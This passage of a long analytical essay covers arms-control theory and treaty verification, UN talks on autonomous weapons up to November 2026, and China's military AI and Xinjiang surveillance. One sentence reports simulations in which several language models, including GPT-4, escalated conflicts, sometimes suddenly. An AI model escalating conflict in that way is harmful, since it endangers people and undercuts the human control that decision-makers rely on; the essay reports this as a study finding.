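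In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling doubted that arms control in this sense would always mean fewer weapons. An agreement to move both sides' missiles onto submarines could count even if the number of missiles rose, because a country that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to shoot first. Donald Brennan, another early theorist, wanted arms control to remove more danger than the control measures themselves created, a condition that turned out to be hard to meet.

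### Why inspections can prevent a deal

Rivals could save money by agreeing not to arm against each other, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this incomplete, because a state can always let inspectors in. Better inspections could only help in the game between A and B, but in practice an inspector checking that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

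In the model, B can arm in secret while A watches. A offers B better terms in some dispute if B doesn't arm, and withdraws the offer if it catches B cheating or if the new weapon appears. Suppose the offer is worth 10 points to B. Each year that B runs a secret programme, it loses 1 point and has a one-in-five chance of producing a weapon worth 40 points, so a year of cheating gains B an average of 0.2 × 40 − 1, or 7 points.

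Suppose also that A's satellites and spies would detect the programme 40 percent of the time. B would then lose the offer with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.52. Cheating would lose B 5.2 points on average but gain it 7, so B cheats. To deter B, A must detect cheating at least 62.5 percent of the time, which requires inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. As B opens up, A learns more that would help it win a war or an arms race, and at some point A would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If A reaches that point only above 80 percent detection, any level from 62.5 to 80 percent will work. If A reaches it at 50 percent, no level of inspection satisfies both governments, and they arm even though both would have preferred a deal.

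The minimum monitoring a deal needs is higher for weapons that a state can build quickly, that would be decisive, or that look like civilian goods. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons can therefore be easier to check than a limit of zero, since a few hidden bombs matter less to a country that already has 100. If inspectors could learn only whether the inspected state was cheating, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

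The model assumes that A punishes the cheating it detects. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. If A punished only half the cheating it detected in the example, B's average loss would be at most 6 points, and B would cheat even if A detected all of it. The institute also doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their aims.

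### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. He had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the war. This is hard to know, because the United States might have wanted Saddam gone anyway, but his behaviour fits their theory well.

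Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would notice a new one. Governments could hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter. The limits held until the mid-1930s.

The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Checking compliance would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how few military supplies it had, which the head of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". If France learned of the shortage, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

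Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller, mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated. For that treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories.

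Negotiators eventually settled on narrower inspections. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations and lower military spending, so the new inspections were probably necessary for the treaty but not enough to produce it.

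### Five precedents

| Agreement | Military value of the weapons | How easy to check | Parties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties, 1972–2026 | Very high | Fairly easy with satellites and, from 1988, inspectors | Mainly two | Large cuts, but no limits remain |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Disputed | Very hard, and no inspections | Nearly 190 | Huge secret Soviet programme |
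| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Limited against a prepared army | Moderate, with routine inspections | 193 | All declared stocks destroyed, but some later use |
| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Hard before use, and no inspections | About 110 | No known large-scale use |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Moderate | Moderate, through members' reports and outside monitors | About 160 | Over 55 million mines destroyed, but major powers outside and five members gone |

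The nuclear treaties limited the most valuable weapons and had the most intrusive inspections. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports 1,391 inspections in 13 years, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and then Russia. The treaty's yearly quotas allowed each side a total of 185 short-notice inspections, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service.

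Inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each side used all 18 inspections it was allowed in the first year, and that they exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces.

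Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. Washington did act, but the five-year delay partly supports the complaint that it is slow to respond to violations.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred germ attacks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

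Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheaters and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. This objection resembles the case Coe and Vaynman describe, in which no level of openness is both enough to assure one side of compliance and safe for the other.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who visited about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators attributed several later chemical attacks to its forces. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Inspectors can confirm the destruction of a declared stock much more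 easily than they can show that no undeclared weapons exist. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of almost any suspicious site, but no member has ever done so.

The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN convention under which diplomats now discuss autonomous weapons. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows armies to keep using laser rangefinders. In 1995, China was already offering a blinding laser for sale, and the United States cancelled its own project. Neither army depended on such weapons, so it is difficult to tell how much of the restraint came from the ban.

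Canada led the landmine negotiations outside the usual UN bodies, so no single government could block them. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, but it still made mines less respectable, and American forces hardly used them for decades. Russia, however, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, had given up a useful weapon that their most dangerous neighbour kept. They announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals have since taken effect.

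### Nuclear arms control after New START

New START stopped working properly well before it ended. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, saying the plan to resume inspections gave the United States unilateral advantages (Arms Control Association). In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation of the treaty for the first time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia suspended its participation the next month. Both countries said they were still observing the numerical limits, but neither could inspect the other to check.

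New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers, and its end left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026)). President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the limits during negotiations. Trump's administration wants China included, and Russia wants Britain and France included.

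Limits on weapons are harder to agree on when more countries are involved. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, and China may have about 1,000 by 2030, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Equal limits for all three countries would either leave China room to expand or require very deep American and Russian cuts. American planners might also want enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, but neither of those countries would regard that as equality.

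Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a change. But Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five long-established nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

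Some smaller Cold War measures survive. The United States and Russia still warn each other before certain missile launches, and both run round-the-clock centres for urgent messages. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests China could join such arrangements, and perhaps later promise to observe the old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has, so the promise would be easier to get but less valuable.

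### Why AI is harder to count

Most military AI resembles the aircraft of the 1930s more than the battleships. Developers can retrain a civilian program that recognises lorries to recognise rocket launchers, and an army can copy the result onto thousands of drones. A state could therefore cheat quickly, and its rival would see little evidence of it. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about cyber weapons, which they expect to be harder to limit than warships.

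Inspections would also reveal more, because an inspector who could read the targeting software might copy it or learn how to fool it. Russian crews already try to fool such software with tyres and paint. AI therefore increases the openness a deal needs while reducing how much an army can safely allow.

Verifying a rule that a person must approve each attack would depend on the attacking army's own logs, because the damage looks the same whether or not a person approved the attack. The army could alter the logs, and logs detailed enough to convince a rival would also reveal which sensors had found the target.

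A device like the INF sensor might help. A sealed recorder could store only the times when the officer saw the target and approved the strike, and a code identifying the weapon. Inspectors could check how long the officer took without learning how the army found the target. But they could not be sure that every drone had a recorder, or that the officer had used that time to review the target.

Large data centres are easier to find. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposed limits on tracking them. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not what the chips inside are doing.

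The laser ban is an encouraging precedent for acting early, but it is probably too late to do the same for drone guidance, which Ukraine and Russia already rely on. Like the landmine ban, an agreement without the main military powers could still discourage some sales and uses. But its members would face the same pressure as Finland and Poland if a hostile neighbour kept the weapons.

### Whether nuclear arms control is a good model

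In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use nuclear arms control as their main guide. They argue that it dealt with comparably catastrophic risks and offers the longest record of hostile superpowers making verifiable agreements. AI researchers also know its basic ideas, such as deterrence. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want their colleagues to develop the tools AI inspectors would need.

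The INF Treaty posed another verification problem. The Soviet Union had two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, and the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that could distinguish them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody could have relied on such a device when the negotiations began, which is a good reason not to treat today's verification methods as the limit of what is possible.

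But the neutron detector measured a physical property, and experts from both countries could agree on the result. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that no comparable test can show what an AI model will do. They cite simulations in which five language models, including GPT-4, all escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now old, but the difficulty remains. An AI inspector might have to predict a model's decisions in a crisis that has never happened, which is harder than counting missiles, as nuclear inspectors did.

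The nuclear comparison can mislead in other ways. Fujimoto and Benz repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs less physical infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and it may change substantially while diplomats negotiate. The point about infrastructure applies better to copying a finished model than to training a leading one. Despite these differences, Kissinger and Allison wanted the United States to start talks with China.

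The Biological Weapons Convention may be the closer match for most military AI. Fujimoto and Benz attribute its lack of inspections to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the overlap between civilian and military work. They expect software to be even harder to verify. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the convention, and a treaty on military AI might fail to prevent similar violations.

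One proposal is to limit the computing power used for military AI and leave civilian AI alone, which would avoid much of the economic cost. Its proponents present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis to test. Even if the link holds, inspectors would have to tell a military training run from a civilian one, and an army could train its model in a commercial data centre or buy one that a company had already trained.

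Fujimoto and Benz also concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. For example, two governments could notify each other before large exercises with autonomous drones, or agree on whom to call when a drone crosses a border by mistake. A government could still lie in such a call, but it would not have to let anyone inspect its software.

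## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats at the UN in Geneva still disagree about whether to have a treaty on autonomous weapons, so they have not yet started arguing about inspections. In November 2026 most of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they settled for two more years of work on a text that may not be binding.

### How the talks work

The talks take place under the CCW, which consists of a short general treaty and separate protocols for particular weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons covered. Supporters of binding rules want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

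The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a protocol or even a meeting's agenda. This rule keeps countries in the CCW that might leave if a majority could outvote them, and the members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But the rule also makes new agreements rare. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A 2003 protocol does, however, cover clearing unexploded munitions.

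In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts (Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). A formal group of governmental experts, the GGE, took over in 2017. Any party can attend, and the group works by consensus. In 2021 the parties failed to agree on a way forward at their review conference, a meeting they hold about every five years. Amnesty International blamed opposition from Russia and the United States.

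Two years later the parties gave the GGE the new task of writing "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a list of suggestions, so governments could draft rules before agreeing whether the rules would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as positions changed.

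### What the draft prohibits and what it regulates

The draft prohibits some autonomous weapons and sets conditions for using the rest. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks, even if a person has set its target parameters in advance.

The December draft bars states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also bars states from aiming autonomous weapons at civilians. The laws of war already forbid most of this for every weapon. The draft does not include one of the Red Cross's main demands, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

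For all other autonomous weapons, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That phrase is about as elastic as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the draft goes on to list measures that states should take:

- A person must assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
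- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, for instance by learning during the mission.
- Operators should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or neutralise itself.
- It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy rocket launchers in a valley. She confines them to a 10-by-10-kilometre area for one hour, allows at most twenty attacks, and has good reason to think that no civilian vehicle there looks like a launcher. She could comply with the draft without anyone seeing a launcher before a drone hits it. She exercises her judgment by setting these limits, and the draft gives no maximum figures for the area or duration.

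The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic tests and steps to counter automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily). It does not provide for inspectors, so each state would investigate its own incidents.

Applied to weapons and software described earlier, the December draft would change surprisingly little:

| System | Does the draft cover it? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
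| Ukrainian drone with a target lock | Probably not, since a pilot selects the truck | None |
| Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia, if it chose its own target | Yes | Small, since existing law already forbids attacks on civilian objects |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s | Yes | Tighter limits on where and how long it could search |
| Maven and Lavender | No, since people approve the attacks | None |

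### The September compromise

The GGE adopted its final text in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after the United States and Russia insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. At a meeting the following week, Brazil complained that the text had also lost the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit, according to an automatic UN transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

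The United States also gave some ground. In March its delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The September text refers to "control and human judgment". But Turkey stated for the record that this wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control. If other governments read it the same way, the wording will restrain armies much less than campaigners hope.

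In den Bosch also said, in remarks the United Nations transcribed, that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An army therefore could not escape the rules by describing a drone with an autonomous mode as a piloted drone. He also distinguished a specific group of targets picked by the attackers, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the machine chooses. This distinction helps classify the drone swarm that arrives after a tank formation has scattered. If the drones then search the area for any tank, they seem to be choosing within a category, and the system would count as autonomous.

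### Who wants a treaty, and who thinks existing law is enough

The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and to restrict the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR, in a report that KPBS carried as *Killer robots* (2026), that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection would therefore remain even if more reliable models resolved Dario Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons.

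Austria, one of the most active supporters of a treaty, told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". It also warned that without common rules, each country would apply the law in its own way.

Russia said at the same meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that international law already applies fully to these weapons, that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States praised the agreed text and asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that both countries prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty. India wanted more time for deliberation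 and warned against "stigmatization" of new technology. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan outlet summarising Reuters.

Existing law already prohibits the clearest abuses, such as attacking a civilian petrol station. It is much vaguer about a commander who releases a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit, because it does not specify how much she must know or how recent that knowledge must be. A new protocol could answer those questions with limits on area and time. But the draft contains no numbers and its supporters have proposed none. Without them, a binding protocol would leave governments almost as free to interpret the rules as they are now.

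China has supported new rules in general terms while defining the weapons narrowly. In a position paper for the 2018 talks, it listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a drone with an off switch would fall outside the definition, so China could support a ban on these terms without giving anything up.

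In September China joined the consensus on a much broader definition, which does not require that a weapon be unstoppable. This may be a real change, but the text leaves room for a different definition later, and China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" next mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, described China's position to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### The votes in New York

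No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia (The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*). A milder resolution received 156 votes in 2025. The United States had voted for similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024.

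The United States and Russia also opposed two wider resolutions in 2025. The committee approved one on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5, and one on AI in nuclear command by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

These resolutions are not binding, and a government gives up little by voting for one. A better measure of support is how many states said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 42 in September 2025. By September 2026 there were 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Support had grown quickly, but under the consensus rule any one party could still block agreement.

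### The conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, to be finished within a year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, whose term was about to end, asked delegates in a video message to act against "these merciless weapons".

Russia objected that morning to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. Without agreement on this, the conference could not adopt an agenda. Its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, stopped the session before noon and began private consultations, and six hours later he was still looking for a solution. The Russian representative had promised him "full, positive and constructive support". Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid public criticism of its drones in Ukraine.

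The United States proposed spending five years on the subject. KPBS describes this as a plan to discuss optional guidelines, while an AFP report in Exame, *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026), describes it as a timetable for negotiations. A diplomat told AFP that by Friday only one delegation was still actively opposing the start of negotiations. The diplomat did not name the delegation, but other participants called Russia the main obstacle, and Russia had been demanding changes to the final document. Several states that are not parties to the convention could not attend the closed talks, and on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the president about their exclusion.

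Delegates argued through the night until about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to Thöni, some had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The mandate instead asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. The GGE may recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, but nobody has promised that it will be. The procedural dispute also used up the time the conference should have spent reviewing states' compliance with the CCW's existing rules.

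Accounts differ over who was responsible. The Guardian, as relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, reported that Russia led the opposition and deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for a consensus. Swiss public television named both countries as opponents of a binding agreement. The Swiss news service Swissinfo, excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, singled out the United States among several opponents of a mandate to negotiate a ban.

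Most of the difference disappears if Russia was blocking the procedure and both Russia and the United States were resisting binding rules. A more cooperative Russia might have allowed the word "negotiate" into the mandate, but the seven states would still not have got their treaty, because the United States did not want one either.

Some American allies may also have been relieved, as they may not have minded the outcome much and could let Russia take the blame for it. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding deal. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. In September France had said it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work with others on a compromise.

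### A half-full glass

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but said it could also be seen as a "glass half full or half empty". Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu told reporters that the possibility of one "is still open", according to Anews, and urged governments to start work on Monday.

Stop Killer Robots called the agreement to extend the talks a "watered-down mandate". In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, said states had agreed just to keep talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Another campaigner told NPR the agreement was a "nothing burger".

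Nakamitsu is right that the GGE's task has changed from writing elements of an instrument to writing the instrument itself. But the campaigners are closer to the truth about the likely result. Any party can still block the text in 2028, or agree to it only after removing whatever would restrict its own weapons, as happened in September. Two years is also a long time in this field. Ukraine took about that long to go from its first order of AI-enhanced drones to testing ones that choose their own targets.

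### Voluntary promises

Governments that dislike treaties could still promise to follow common standards. In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems and be able to switch them off. It covers weapons and decision-support software such as Maven. More than 50 states endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The declaration has no inspections or penalties, and much of it resembles rules the Pentagon already had.

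The declaration first appeared in The Hague, at the opening summit of a series on responsible military AI known as REAIM. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a document at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding statement on human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment. BTW Media reports that the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" (Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*).

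The American refusal weakens Washington's case in Geneva that voluntary guidelines are better than a treaty, because the principles it turned down in A Coruña were voluntary and it could have dropped them at any time. Its policy on military AI had changed since 2023. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, contrasts the proposals of the summit's expert commission, such as never letting AI authorise a nuclear strike, with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which emphasises speed.

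### A treaty without the major powers

The majority could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as groups of states did for landmines and, in 2008, cluster munitions. The General Assembly opened negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban by majority vote, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that ban. In September, Panama raised a half-way option under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough to call it, but adopting a protocol there would still take consensus, by the convention's usual practice.

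Singapore argued most directly against moving the talks to another forum, saying that if the states with significant capabilities stay out, a binding treaty "would then hardly be considered effective". South Africa wants negotiations but also cautioned against moving them. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might begin without any of the countries whose weapons prompted it. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly refuse to join, and India and China probably would too. Ukraine could hardly give up autonomous drones while Russia keeps them.

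A treaty without Russia could still do some good. Its members would not have to weaken the text to win Russia's agreement, so they could include the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. They could also prosecute companies that sell prohibited weapons and refuse to let those weapons cross their territory. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. If about 100 countries adopted matching criminal laws and export controls, they might slow the spread of these weapons, although much of the hardware is ordinary civilian electronics. Slowing the spread to gangs and small armies is a more realistic aim for such a treaty than changing how Russia fights in Ukraine.

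The threat to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW may be more useful than the treaty itself. Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive", and the United States and India also want to keep the talks in the CCW, where each has a veto. The majority can therefore use the threat of leaving as leverage, but only if it is credible. After the failure of 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the best opportunity in years for action elsewhere. Since then regional groups have issued joint statements, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* describes, and the General Assembly has passed its resolutions, but nobody has opened treaty negotiations outside the CCW. If the seven states want a different result in 2028, they would do well to have a text and a list of willing signatories ready before the GGE finishes.

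## China's military AI and the understandings between Beijing and Washington

The UN talks need the consent of 128 governments, but the United States and China can also make promises directly to each other. They have done so three times since 2024: on nuclear weapons, on AI incidents and, in November 2026, on keeping humans involved in major military operations. The November promise is the broadest, but the public knows about it only because the US Treasury secretary described it on television.

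### "Intelligentized" warfare

China's government publishes much less about its military AI than the American government does, so outsiders rely on official doctrine, military journals, purchase notices and patents. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expects an era of "intelligentized" warfare. In today's "informatized" warfare, networks carry data between sensors, commanders and weapons, and people interpret most of it. In intelligentized warfare, software would also interpret the data, propose plans and coordinate large numbers of uncrewed weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, China said this kind of war was on the horizon. In 2022 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

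According to the Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military, the PLA hopes to use such software to search data on American forces for the few points everything else depends on, such as a satellite link or a handful of tanker aircraft. The PLA would then attack those first. The Pentagon wants to make decisions faster than its enemies, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told Voice of America that the PLA does too.

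### What the PLA buys

Some of the best public evidence on the PLA's AI purchases comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA announced in 2023 and 2024. More than 1,500 organisations won at least one. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were still the leading suppliers, but most repeat winners were companies that reported no state ownership.

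CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) looked at what PLA units asked suppliers to build during the same two years. The units wanted decision-support software, programs that combine satellite and sensor data, better ways to track ships, drone control systems, and tools for making deepfakes. Apart from the deepfakes, much of this resembles what Maven and its suppliers provide to the Pentagon.

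Language models appear in more recent documents. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is about five milliseconds per scenario, so the system was probably running small variations in parallel. The reported speed does not measure the quality of its assessments.

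None of this shows how much AI the PLA has in service. Tenders and patents show only what units want and what engineers have thought of, and the most sensitive purchases are presumably secret. In September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing, but a parade cannot show how these machines behave when their radio links are jammed.

The PLA is unlikely to have a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Chinese law requires companies to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek cannot withdraw a model that the PLA has already downloaded. Foreign companies have no more control over models they release for download. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA's main research academy had built a military chatbot on a Meta model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

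### Surveillance at home

China's government has used AI against its own citizens on a larger scale than it is known to have used it in battle. In Xinjiang, a western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, police use a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines checkpoint records, phone data, camera images and reports from officials to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated lawful behaviour as suspicious, including using too much electricity, avoiding the front door and having WhatsApp on a phone.

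According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its internment camps, and detained 706 others on criminal grounds, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

Analysts used SKYNET to find couriers, and they could in principle discover that a man it flagged was only a lorry driver. Most people on the Xinjiang list may not have done anything an investigator could check. The government wanted to find people who might one day be disloyal, and once someone was in a camp, no later event could show that the program had flagged them wrongly.

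Language models make surveillance cheaper because they can read what people write. *The Party's AI*, a 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes how Chinese authorities and companies use AI for censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and are developing models in minority languages that can monitor public opinion. Dario Amodei's worry that AI could be used to summarise everyone's week also applies to China, where there are fewer legal obstacles to doing so.

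### The party, its officers and the machines

The PLA is the army of the Communist Party, not of the Chinese state. Xi chairs the commission that commands it, and its units have political commissars who share authority with the commanders. Its AI therefore has to serve the party's hold on power as well as national defence, which helps explain why its AI work covers both public opinion and drones.

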